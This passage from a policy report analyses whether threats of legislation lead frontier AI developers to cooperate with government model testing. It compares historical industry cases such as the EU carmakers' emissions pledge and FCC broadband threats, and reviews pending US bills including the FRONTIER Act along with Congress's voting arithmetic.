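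The number of bills helps explain the companies' concern. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer's count of 1,000 AI-related bills in state and federal legislatures in the first four months of 2025. Most bills never become law, so the danger is smaller than the count suggests, but a company that sells one model nationwide has to worry about the strictest state.

OpenAI's later proposal for a federal framework fits this explanation. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI specified preemption of state law far more fully than the methods of measurement, the thresholds, or the bodies that would assess models. OpenAI would be unlikely to propose a federal testing law if its main aim were to avoid one, and the detail on preemption suggests that it mostly wanted relief from state laws.

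The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, says some firms want to get ahead of harsher laws, but it thinks a likelier motive is to burden smaller rivals with rules that a big company can afford. It applies Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", named after the bootleggers who profited from bans on Sunday liquor sales that Baptists supported on principle. In R Street's account, large AI developers are the bootleggers and safety campaigners are the Baptists.

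For a developer with that motive, L would be negative under the right law, because the developer would gain more from the law than it lost. It might volunteer for tests to help write the standard its competitors would have to meet. R Street supports this mainly with evidence of fierce competition, including an 80 percent fall in quality-adjusted prices since 2023. That shows why an incumbent might want protection, but not that any incumbent has sought it through testing. SB 1047 fits the theory poorly, since it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have spared most small firms. OpenAI opposed it anyway, which is easier to explain if the company disliked having a state law.

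### What developers would do if each view were right

The table sets out what to expect from a developer when the prospects for legislation change.

| If developers think... | When a bill dies | When a bill passes | When an election makes laws likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| the threat is empty | They go on testing only where it is useful to them. | They do what the law requires and are surprised to have to. | They change nothing until a law is about to pass. |
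| the threat is real | They cut back if they were testing to stop that bill, but not if they expect another soon. | They comply and use cooperation to head off or soften the next law. | They offer testers more before the new legislators start work. |
| the president is the danger | They change nothing. | They cooperate less if the law limits his power over releases, and more if it adds to it. | They react much more to a presidential election than to a congressional one. |
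| the wrong law is the danger | They relax if it was a state bill, and lobby harder if it was the federal bill they wanted. | After a state law, they offer Washington more in return for preemption. After a federal law that displaces the states, they have less reason to exceed it. | They try to settle with the outgoing Congress if they expect worse terms from the next one. |

Steady cooperation is consistent with all four views, because testing has benefits of its own. Developers' behavior when the odds of legislation change is more informative, and the most useful case would be the defeat of a bill they feared. If they then gave testers less time or withheld versions of their models that lack safeguards, while the president's attitude stayed the same, that would be strong evidence that the bill had mattered. However, outsiders may not be able to see these changes.

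The November 2026 election changed the odds of legislation, though people disagree about how much. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, won seats in the House of Representatives. But 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future, the industry super PAC, won too, many of them in safe seats.

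Democrats who want to rein in the industry sound confident. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar called for the new House majority to make protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" a top priority, and that Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives many subpoenas. Trump can veto a bill, but a committee can demand documents without his signature. If developers fear legislators, the prospect of explaining a refusal under oath should make them more cooperative with testers in early 2027. Greater cooperation would be much weaker evidence of that fear if the White House were pressing them at the time.

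### Which views can be true together

A developer could believe without contradiction that Congress is paralyzed and that the president is dangerous. Congress's failure to act adds to his power, because no statute limits what he may ask of a developer. Conner wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever the executive restricts a model, and a company that has just had a launch delayed might well agree with him.

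A developer that fears the president may also want a federal law, as Ball's comparison with cryptocurrency suggests. A developer may also take the threat of legislation seriously because it fears one kind of law and would welcome another. R Street attributes both motives to the industry.

The belief that Congress cannot legislate is harder to reconcile with a campaign for federal preemption, since preemption also takes an act of Congress. Leading the Future planned to spend up to $125 million in 2026 on candidates who favor a single national approach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Its donors, who include OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, must think Congress has some chance of acting. They could think the chance is small and still fund the campaign, because relief from fifty sets of rules may be worth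 the money.

The view that the threat is empty contradicts the view that it is real only if both concern the same law in the same legislature at the same time. A developer might dismiss the threat of a law from Congress but take one from California's legislature seriously, or might have dismissed both in 2023 and take both seriously in 2026. Developers also differ in which laws they want. Anthropic pledged $20 million to Public First, a group that supports candidates who favor stricter oversight, so it may welcome a bill that alarms OpenAI.

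### Where the views part

People who agree on most of these facts still disagree about whether Congress can act. When Wiener complained of paralysis in 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren, who welcomed the veto of his bill, said that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance", according to TechTarget. By June 2026 Ball thought that Congress finally had a serious, bipartisan proposal in the draft Great American AI Act, though he expected it to take time. Those who call the threat empty can point out that Lofgren had already described Congress as moving in 2024.

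The California veto can be read as evidence for or against the threat's credibility. Teri Olle, whose organization co-sponsored SB 1047, took the bill's defeat as proof of the technology industry's power, and a developer that drew the same lesson would fear the next bill less. In the same press release, Wiener said the debate had forced major labs to "get specific" about the protections they could offer. If so, the bill influenced developers without becoming law, as a credible threat should. This leaves open whether, after the veto, they kept to what they had offered.

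Europe has already carried out its threat to regulate, but that may be weak evidence of what Congress will do, and it may not even convince developers that a law would bind them tightly. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may be part of the reason. Someone who thinks the threat is real can still cite the Act as proof that a large legislature can regulate frontier models. Ball treats Europe's rules mainly as a growing burden on American companies and hopes that internationally accepted private audits could relieve it.

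The views also differ on whether cooperation rises and falls with the threat. Hersey's account implies that it should, whereas developers that test for their own benefit would pay little attention to the legislative calendar. Settling this would require comparing the dates of bills, vetoes and elections with what developers gave testers at the time, and a list of signed agreements records only part of what they gave.

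The sharpest disagreement is over whose power developers fear most. UK AISI lost access in September 2026 at the White House's request. This fits the view that developers fear the president most, but Parliament's threat was vague and the labs are American. A harder test would be a case where a developer had to choose between the president and a Congress about to pass a law.

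## How threats of legislation worked in other industries

Governments have threatened to regulate chemical, car and internet companies unless they changed their conduct. Many of these threats are old enough for researchers to compare what the companies promised with what they later did, which is not yet possible for AI testing.

### Toxic releases and conservation groups

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett look for the effect of legislative threats in data on American toxic pollution. They start from the idea that citizens who want a law have to organize, learn about the problem and lobby. A firm can therefore prevent a law by cleaning up until the remaining pollution is no longer worth that effort to them.

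Nobody can observe the threat of regulation directly, so one study used membership of conservation groups as a proxy. If many people already belong to such groups, a campaign is easier to organize and a law is more likely. The study found that firms reduced their releases of toxic chemicals more when this measure of the threat was higher.

This is better evidence that firms respond to organized citizens than that they fear legislators. A place with many conservationists probably also has customers who avoid polluters, employees who complain and newspapers that report spills. A factory manager might cut emissions in response to any of them, without considering the threat of legislation.

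The cuts were also easy to see because, although factories chose how much to clean up, federal law required them to report their toxic releases to a public register. AI testing has no such register, so the public cannot look up how long CAISI had with a model or which version the developer provided.

The economists' model suggests that the threat to AI developers has grown in one respect, because campaign groups such as Public First have already paid much of the cost of organizing. They can campaign for the next testing bill more cheaply than a group starting from nothing.

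### Whether firms keep promises made under threat

A threat may persuade a firm to make a promise but not to keep it. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, examines when industrial facilities that had committed to regulating themselves went on to improve their compliance. It uses data from 1993 to 2003 on American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act.

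Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a history of poor compliance.

Short and Toffel's explanation is that enforcement can strengthen or weaken a firm's own sense that it ought to obey. This fits what Braithwaite saw in nursing homes, where managers made expensive improvements because they thought the inspector was right. Another possibility is that regulators make explicit threats mostly to firms they already distrust, in which case the threat would be a sign of a firm's reluctance rather than the cause of it.

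Either explanation complicates the case for threats. The decision rule set out earlier predicts whether a developer will agree to testing, but not how well it will cooperate afterwards. A developer that agrees only to stop a bill has little reason to assign its best engineers to help testers, or to tell them about a weakness they have missed.

The result should not be applied too directly to AI, for two reasons. The Clean Air Act was already in force, so regulators were threatening particular facilities with penalties that required no new law. A threat of legislation can also last for years, giving a developer a continuing reason to perform well. Still, the finding on surveillance suggests governments should put at least as much effort into checking what developers hand over as into persuading them to sign.

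### The carmakers' promise

The European carmakers' agreement of 1998 is a rare case in which a government put a conditional threat in writing. The average new car sold in the European Union in 1995 emitted 186 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer. The member states' environment ministers wanted to cut this to 120 grams by 2005, or 2010 at the latest. They were willing to achieve most of the reduction through an agreement with the industry, while the European Parliament wanted binding limits.

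The European Commission's *Implementing the EC strategy to reduce CO2 emissions from cars* (1998) describes the end of its negotiations with the European Automobile Manufacturers Association (ACEA). At Parliament's invitation, the Commission, which proposes EU laws, declared on June 29, 1998, that it would consider binding legislation if the talks failed. ACEA sent its written commitment four weeks later. The timing suggests that the threat helped, although the two sides may already have been close to a deal.

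ACEA, backed by eleven manufacturers, promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams by 2008, about 70 percent of the way from 186 grams to 120. ACEA also gave an estimated range for 2003, later set at 165 to 170 grams, but did not promise to reach it. It assumed that, in return, its commitment would be a "complete and sufficient substitute" for new rules on fuel consumption or carbon dioxide as long as it kept its word. The Commission accepted the agreement but kept its right to propose laws.

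The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 5 February 1999 on the reduction of CO2 emissions* (1999) made the threat more precise. The Commission said it intended to propose a law if ACEA missed the 2008 target or made too little progress towards it, judged partly by the 2003 range. But it would not have to act if it was satisfied that the industry could not be held accountable for the causes of the failure.

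Carmakers outside ACEA could have benefited from its promise without sharing the cost, and ACEA had said it assumed its members would not suffer unfair competition. The Commission therefore sought equivalent promises from other manufacturers. The Japanese and Korean associations agreed to reach 140 grams by 2009 (European Union, 2009).

### What the carmakers did, and when the law came

Average emissions from new cars fell too slowly to meet the 140-gram target. A European Parliament summary of the monitoring data gives an average of 158.7 grams in 2007 and 153.5 grams in 2008. The 2008 figure was about 71 percent of the way from the 1995 average to the target. These figures cover the whole market, including Japanese and Korean cars, so they only roughly measure ACEA's own performance. The European Commission (2010) concluded that the strategy built on these promises had only partly achieved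 its objectives.

It is unclear from these averages how much of the improvement the agreement caused. Drivers have their own reasons to want cars that burn less fuel, and manufacturers would have introduced some better engines anyway, though the threat may have sped this up.

In February 2007, the European Commission turned to legislation in its *Results of the review of the Community Strategy to reduce CO2 emissions* (2007). It planned to propose a legal framework by mid-2008, according to a summary by the European Parliament (2007). German carmakers and the German government had fueled intense controversy over the plan, but Agence Europe's *Commission to present revised CO2 emission reduction strategy for cars on Wednesday* treated the decision to legislate as settled. The EU adopted a binding regulation in 2009, eleven years after ACEA made its promise.

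Some politicians thought the Commission had waited far too long. In a European Parliament (2007) debate that October, Chris Davies, who was leading Parliament's work on the subject, asked why there was still no law some five years after the carmakers' failure had become evident. He said each month of delay made the original goals harder to reach. Even if the carmakers had always believed the threat, they had gained years without binding limits. Glachant's model allows for delay as a motive.

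Emissions fell faster after the Commission announced that it would legislate. Average emissions fell by 5.2 grams between 2007 and 2008, compared with about 2.3 grams a year over the previous twelve years. This is weak evidence that an imminent law had more effect than a distant one, because the economic crisis may have caused some of the fall, and carmakers, who need years to develop a model, had little time to redesign the cars they sold in 2008.

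Legislation did not guarantee success either. The Commission's 2007 strategy aimed to reach the equivalent of 120 grams by 2012 through binding rules and related measures. According to another European Parliament summary, a later evaluation found that the strategy would probably miss this goal too. Legislators who replace a failed promise with a statute still have to choose a target that companies can meet and a deadline for meeting it.

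### An instruction to American broadband companies

American broadband companies faced a vaguer threat. In 2004, Federal Communications Commission (FCC) chairman Michael Powell gave a speech setting out four "Internet Freedoms" that he expected the industry to respect, including users' freedom to reach applications of their choice. The FCC had not adopted a rule requiring this. *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (Brito, 2014) describes what happened next.

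The FCC began investigating Madison River Communications, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls. In less than a month, the company agreed to follow Powell's principles and paid $15,000. It did not admit wrongdoing or concede that the FCC had authority over the matter.

In 2008 the FCC found that Comcast, a much larger company, had violated a policy statement that drew heavily on Powell's principles. Comcast chose to go to court, and in 2010 the judges held that the law the FCC had relied on gave it no jurisdiction over the company's internet service. The FCC then adopted similar rules through its formal procedure, and Verizon challenged those as well.

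Madison River may have paid the $15,000 because a lawsuit would have cost far more. Comcast could afford to test in court whether the FCC had the power it claimed. The frontier developers include some of the richest companies in the world, so they are more like Comcast than Madison River. An official who exaggerates her powers when she asks them for a model risks a court ruling that she lacks those powers, although a developer that wants good relations with the government may decide not to sue.

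### Internet platforms after a bill fails or passes

Internet companies feared two bills against online piracy, SOPA and PIPA, but Congress passed neither. Álvarez Ugarte notes that major internet companies later adopted some of the provisions voluntarily, in what the researcher Natasha Tusikov called "secret handshake deals". The pressure behind a bill can therefore outlast its defeat. The companies may have feared another bill, or they may have wanted better relations with the copyright owners who had asked for the first two.

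TikTok, by contrast, moved the default storage of its American users' data to servers owned by Oracle, an American company, to ease concerns about its Chinese parent, but Congress still passed a law against TikTok in April 2024. The move evidently did not satisfy legislators, perhaps because it left the company's ownership unchanged. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by offering more access when legislators want the power to block a release.

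Companies can also withdraw concessions when control of the government changes. Biden administration officials pressed Facebook to do more about false claims concerning Covid-19. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told a House committee that this pressure had been wrong. In January 2025 he announced the end of the company's American fact-checking program, a change that supporters of the incoming administration had demanded. He may have had other reasons, but the episode suggests that a company may not keep its promises to officials after they leave office.

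### Targets, deadlines and the power to act

The carmakers' agreement was much easier to enforce than Powell's instruction. The table compares both with CAISI's voluntary testing.

| | European carmakers | American broadband companies | CAISI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials asked for | An average of 140 grams per kilometer | Respect for four general freedoms | Access to models, on terms agreed with each developer |
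| When companies had to deliver | By 2008, with a check in 2003 | From the time of Powell's speech | Often before a model's release |
| How officials could check | Yearly data on new cars | Investigations of individual companies | CAISI's own dealings with each developer |
| Who could carry out the threat | The Commission could propose a law, but ministers and Parliament had to agree | The FCC, until a court rejected its claim to authority | Congress |

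A measurable target helped the Commission prove that the carmakers had failed. ACEA could argue about why emissions were 153 grams instead of 140, but it could not plausibly deny missing the target. A promise to respect users' freedom left much more room for argument, as does a promise of "early access" to AI models unless it states how many days testers will have and whether they will receive a version without safeguards.

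The carmakers' deadline made clear when to expect a result, but it also gave officials a reason to wait. The 2003 check was supposed to reduce this problem, but Davies' complaint suggests that it did not do so enough. AI models become obsolete much faster than cars, so an agreement that postponed judgment for ten years would be almost useless. Legislators could instead review developers' cooperation after each major release.

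The Commission also proposed a monitoring system that used the member states' own figures instead of the industry's, and a joint review with ACEA of the assumptions behind the promise. Without independent data, a company can cut back without anyone noticing, and a refusal raises the chance of a law only if legislators learn about it. A developer that openly leaves the testing program therefore takes a greater risk of legislation than one that stays but gives testers a few days less with each model.

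Finally, the Commission could propose a law, and both institutions that had to approve it had already said they wanted cleaner cars. CAISI cannot introduce a bill in Congress. The carmakers still did not meet their target on time, but the Commission's advantages made it easier to show that the promise had failed and to replace it with a law.

Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most, and the European and American companies also differed in their products, costs and political allies. The comparison is more useful as a guide to what an AI testing agreement would need if legislators wanted to act on a broken promise.

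### The dispute over governing by threat

Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defended threats by regulators in fast-changing industries but thought they were much harder to justify in settled ones. He argued that when officials know little about a new technology, a formal rule may lock their early mistakes into law for years. If they do nothing, the industry may settle its habits before the public has any influence. A threat is quick, and officials can usually withdraw it.

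Brito replied that regulators can instead open inquiries, hold workshops and order staff investigations, and can issue emergency rules when they have to act fast. He also doubted that officials who know too little to write a good rule would know enough to make a good threat. A mistaken threat can do as much damage as a mistaken rule if companies obey it.

Brito's main objection was that threats let officials avoid the public comment and court review that normally accompany a rule. Companies also find it harder to plan when they have to guess what an official wants. Wu had tried to limit abuse by listing improper uses of threats, such as evading limits set by Congress. Brito answered that nobody would enforce the list, and that Powell's instruction, which Wu had praised, seemed to be one of those improper uses.

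Brito is persuasive about the harm mistakes cause, but he says less about what the public loses during an inquiry. Powell gave his speech in 2004, and the FCC did not adopt formal rules until 2010. In an industry that releases new models every few months, a six-year delay would leave the most important decisions to the companies.

Álvarez Ugarte accepts that officials will always use threats but wants the public to be able to see them. He and his colleagues examined 92 contacts and other events from 2021 that a federal court had described in a lawsuit over the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies. Almost three-quarters of them (67) were emails, calls or meetings. Critics have disputed the court's account, and a Supreme Court majority found the evidence inadequate, but the figures are still a useful indication of how much of this pressure outsiders would normally miss.

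He proposes that officials keep records of their contacts with companies and disclose them regularly, especially those that could harm other people's rights. Courts alone cannot oversee these contacts, because they see the messages only if somebody sues. Companies rarely sue, and the people affected often don't know that an official has asked for anything.

### Which arguments apply to confidential testing

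Wu's main condition clearly holds for frontier AI, because the technology is changing fast and officials still have much to learn about it. But he was defending regulators who might later issue a rule or bring a case. CAISI can do neither to a developer that declines a test, so if its staff warned a developer about legislation, only Congress could carry out the threat.

Brito's call for investigation before regulation partly supports testing, because a government that examines a model gathers the facts it would need to write a sensible rule. His objection about procedure is stronger if officials use the results to ask for something else. If an official privately suggests that a developer delay a model's release by a month, the developer has no formal order to challenge and the public has no chance to comment.

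Álvarez Ugarte's proposal would need some changes for AI testing, since he was writing about internet platforms. A full test report might explain how to bypass a model's safeguards, so governments have good reason to keep parts of it secret. They could still publish the date of each request, the office that made it, how long testers had with the model and whether anyone mentioned legislation. If the existence of an unreleased model were a trade secret, governments could publish these details after its launch.

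Such a record would help outsiders judge whether developers cooperate out of fear or because they value the tests. It might also make some developers less frank and lead officials to put less in writing. Álvarez Ugarte warns that existing disclosure duties are easy to evade in many countries, so officials would have to log their phone calls as well as their emails.

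## Whether Congress could carry out the threat

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI, though its members had written many bills. Four of these bills matter most to a developer deciding whether to cooperate with CAISI, but only two would clearly make government testing compulsory.

### What the main bills would compel

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the earliest of the four bills in September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to cover only the most powerful systems. These developers would have to join an Energy Department testing program and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training.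 A developer that failed to comply could not release its model and would pay at least $1 million a day.

The ban on release enforces only participation in testing. The department would give each developer a report on the risks it had found, but the bill does not let it forbid a release over poor test results. The bill would therefore make access-only testing compulsory, though much more intrusive than CAISI's. It also sets no time limit for the tests, so the department might delay a release by repeatedly asking for more material, without formally blocking it.

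Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) noted that the bill offers the department no new money and no power to regulate developers directly, but predicted the program would "morph into an active regulatory effort". The bill's text partly supports this prediction. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, covering matters such as licensing. It would also have to draw up options, including "potential nationalization", in case superintelligence seemed likely to arrive. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

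Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, took a different approach in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft they released in June 2026. The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also direct three federal science agencies to set up a testbed program, FedScoop reported, and it covered worker training and cybersecurity.

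In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part about frontier models as a separate bill. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by size. Every developer above the 10^26 threshold would have to publish a report on each new model by its release and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a published safety plan and a yearly outside audit. A company above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". These assessors could see its systems and question its staff, and would report to the Commerce Department at least every six months.

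The assessors under the FRONTIER Act would be private organizations. The bill does not require developers to give CAISI a model, so government testing could remain voluntary even if the bill became law.

Representative Josh Gottheimer told an audience in November that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, MeriTalk reported. The American AI Security Act, which he introduced with the Republican Mike Lawler, would send models to the NSA for the 30-day review described earlier. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Substantially modified models would need another review.

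| | Who examines the model | What the developer must do | Whether officials can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | The Energy Department | Take part in tests and hand over code, data and weights on request | Only if the developer does not comply |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Independent verifiers | Publish safety plans and report incidents | No emergency power; the draft relied mainly on fines |
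| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Private auditors and licensed assessors | Publish plans, report incidents and, if very large, open its systems to assessors | Yes, if the Commerce Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
| American AI Security Act (November 2026) | The NSA | Give access before release and supply information on training and safety tests | Generally yes, until the developer carries out NSA recommendations, but not if the government misses its deadline |

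L, from the earlier calculation, differs greatly across the four. A developer with no reason to fear the FRONTIER Act's audits might still fear a review that could delay every major release by two months.

### An emergency power that also limits the president

The FRONTIER Act, which would create a power to stop a model, has attracted more Republican and Democratic sponsors than the other proposals for federal oversight of frontier models. Crowell & Moring counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November.

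Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, its release or its use inside the company. The harm in question must reach the same scale as in Anthropic's draft bill. Anthropic's draft would make the Commerce Department persuade a judge first, but the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary issue an order without a judge's approval. A provisional order could last 45 days, and until a final order followed, the company could challenge it in court only on constitutional grounds. The company could ask for a hearing within the department, where the secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could face up to ten years in prison.

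The bill also defines "imminent" loosely. An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is one that is foreseeable and material. A secretary might therefore argue that a model able to help with a biological weapon already poses an imminent risk, even if nobody is planning an attack. Developers would not know how serious the threat was until a court had ruled on that argument.

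However, the same section would also protect developers by making these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any other restriction imposed on those grounds. This is close to the protection that Dean Ball expected developers to want after the export controls on Anthropic's models. The protection is incomplete because an administration could try to justify a restriction on different grounds, such as trade policy. Even so, a developer more worried about presidential restrictions than about audits might prefer this law to no law.

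### Committees and the calendar

The Great American AI Act covered so many subjects that House leaders would have had to send it to as many as eight committees. Obernolte and Trahan avoided this by splitting it into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that the House Science Committee had approved eleven bills in July containing most of the package, although the article leaves it unclear whether all eleven had gone to that committee. None had reached the House floor. Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process".

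Splitting the package sped up its easier parts but not the hardest one. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, the FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. It was still there in September. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill also has to go through two committees, Energy and Commerce and Intelligence. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to only one, the Senate Commerce Committee. A long AI bill drafted by Sen. Blackburn's office is another possible vehicle for the idea, since it includes an evaluation program under the same headings.

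The FRONTIER Act's supporters have repeatedly had to delay their timetable. In June Trahan planned for passage by the end of the year. In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor, wanted the committee to vote in September and to add language on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face breach (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, after which leaders might combine the package's pieces and hold a floor vote in December.

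Floor time was scarce because the House had only one working week left before it broke for the elections. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, joined 106 other Democrats in asking Johnson to cancel the recess and vote on AI safeguards. Separately, ten members of both parties, including Obernolte and Trahan, asked Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, to speed up AI bills that committees had already approved, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*. Committee approval is therefore weak evidence that a bill will become law, because a party leader can leave it off the schedule.

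The bill had still not passed in the weeks after the election. On December 2, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. Members of Congress were then trying to add AI provisions to the annual defense bill, which attracts unrelated measures because Congress passes one every year. Those provisions concerned exports of advanced chips, and Lau and colleagues reported that both Johnson and Jeffries supported including chip restrictions. The leaders' agreement shows that Congress can act on AI at short notice, but it came after a spy scandal around the head of Nvidia and does not require model testing.

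Any bill that Congress has not passed lapses when its term ends in early January. Gottheimer, Hawley, Obernolte and the others would then have to reintroduce their bills and start with new committees.

### The dispute over state laws

The most damaging disagreement among supporters of a federal law is over how it should treat state laws. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating AI model development. Trahan's office named frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois among those the draft would replace.

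Roll Call reported that Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake". His group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. State legislators from both parties also objected. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a letter from 203 of them in 42 states, who feared that technology companies would use the clause to challenge other state laws in court.

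Some of the strongest opposition came from House Democrats who also want federal rules. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the co-chairs of the Democrats' commission on AI as saying that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". The co-chairs include Gottheimer and Ted Lieu, who wrote the kill switch bill, so the members who wrote the toughest bills had rejected the most developed one.

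Trahan defended her position in an interview with Hendrix, saying, "I will preempt, but only if we're setting the strongest possible federal standard." She argued that the three-year limit would force Congress to revisit the subject and check whether the law was working. The FRONTIER Act then narrowed the clause to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. But the version introduced in July omitted the time limit that Trahan had praised in June. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Trahan's office, again identified the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

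After the election Trahan changed course. On November 19 she released an outline that would make federal law a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but not stricter ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) calls this "floor preemption" and asks who would decide whether a state law was more protective. For example, a California rule might require more frequent audits than the federal one but give auditors less access. Unless the bill named someone to settle such cases, companies and states would probably fight over them in court.

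Lau and colleagues add that the revised bill would expand incident reporting. It would also require audits and disclosure when developers use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

The rewrite makes the bill easier for Democrats to support and harder for Republicans. It also makes the bill less attractive to developers, since those that wanted Congress to replace state laws would now face federal duties on top of the stricter state ones. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, said at a debate on December 1 that the goal should be a consistent national approach. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) mentions the group's estimate that preemption would save the federal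 government about $600 billion through 2035, but the figure depends on assumptions about how quickly people would adopt AI.

A developer that thought L was negative in July, because the bill offered relief from state laws, may therefore think L is positive in December. That developer would now want to prevent the FRONTIER Act, which it previously had reason to lobby for, though no legislator aimed the change at companies that refuse tests.

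Dropping preemption altogether would not solve the problem, because many Republicans want preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but that ban had no federal standard behind it, so the vote did not show how senators would treat a bill that combined preemption with real duties for developers.

### Sixty senators and a veto

After a bill passes the House, a minority of senators can use the filibuster to prevent a final vote on most legislation unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. The new Senate will have 56 Democrats, counting independents who sit with them, and 44 Republicans. Even if every Democrat supported a testing bill, it would need four Republican votes to end debate.

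Finding four is possible. Hawley already has a bill that would compel testing, and before the election John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was revising an older AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican Ted Cruz. Drafts of that bill would make companies legally responsible for reducing the harm their models do, according to a Politico report cited by WLRN. The present Senate has also cleared the barrier on a related subject, voting 73 to 25 on November 9 to advance a bill on federal permits that includes protections for electricity customers near data centers, according to Crowell & Moring. But senators may find it much easier to agree about electricity costs than about who should inspect an unreleased model.

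The president's veto is a higher barrier. Overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House, so they would need up to 31 Republicans there and another 11 in the Senate.

| | Democratic seats from January 2027 | Votes needed | Republicans needed if all Democrats agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | At least 259 | 218 | None |
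| End a filibuster in the Senate | 56 | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | At least 259 | 290 | Up to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 56 | 67 | 11 |

President Trump has given developers reason to expect a veto of a strict bill. When the heads of several AI companies called for slower development in September, he dismissed them and called the claim that AI will take over the world a "hoax". In February his staff had told a Republican leader in Utah's senate by letter that they were "categorically opposed" to a state bill whose requirements for safety plans and incident reports resembled parts of the FRONTIER Act. They may have objected more to state regulation than to the requirements themselves. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, so Trump might well sign a mild federal law that displaced state laws.

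A bill with strong preemption of state laws and light duties would appeal to the president but lose many House Democrats, who will decide what comes to a vote there, while one that lets stricter state laws survive would pass the House more easily but might fail in the Senate or be vetoed. Attaching a testing requirement to a defense bill might avoid this conflict, because vetoing it would also mean rejecting military spending. Gottheimer's bill would fit a defense bill better than the FRONTIER Act because it includes NSA reviews.

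### What the election changed

The election removed a scheduling obstacle to AI bills in the House. In September, Democratic members complained that House leaders would not bring such bills to the floor. Jeffries, a fellow Democrat, is due to replace Johnson as speaker in January and will then control the schedule.

Committee chairs may still slow AI legislation. In October, Jeffries declined to rule out a special panel on AI, which could spare a bill from going through several committees. Some incoming chairs then lobbied against the panel to protect their authority, according to Semafor reporting cited by Lau and colleagues. On December 1, Democratic senators re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint House-Senate committee on AI. Schumer had not said whether he would create one.

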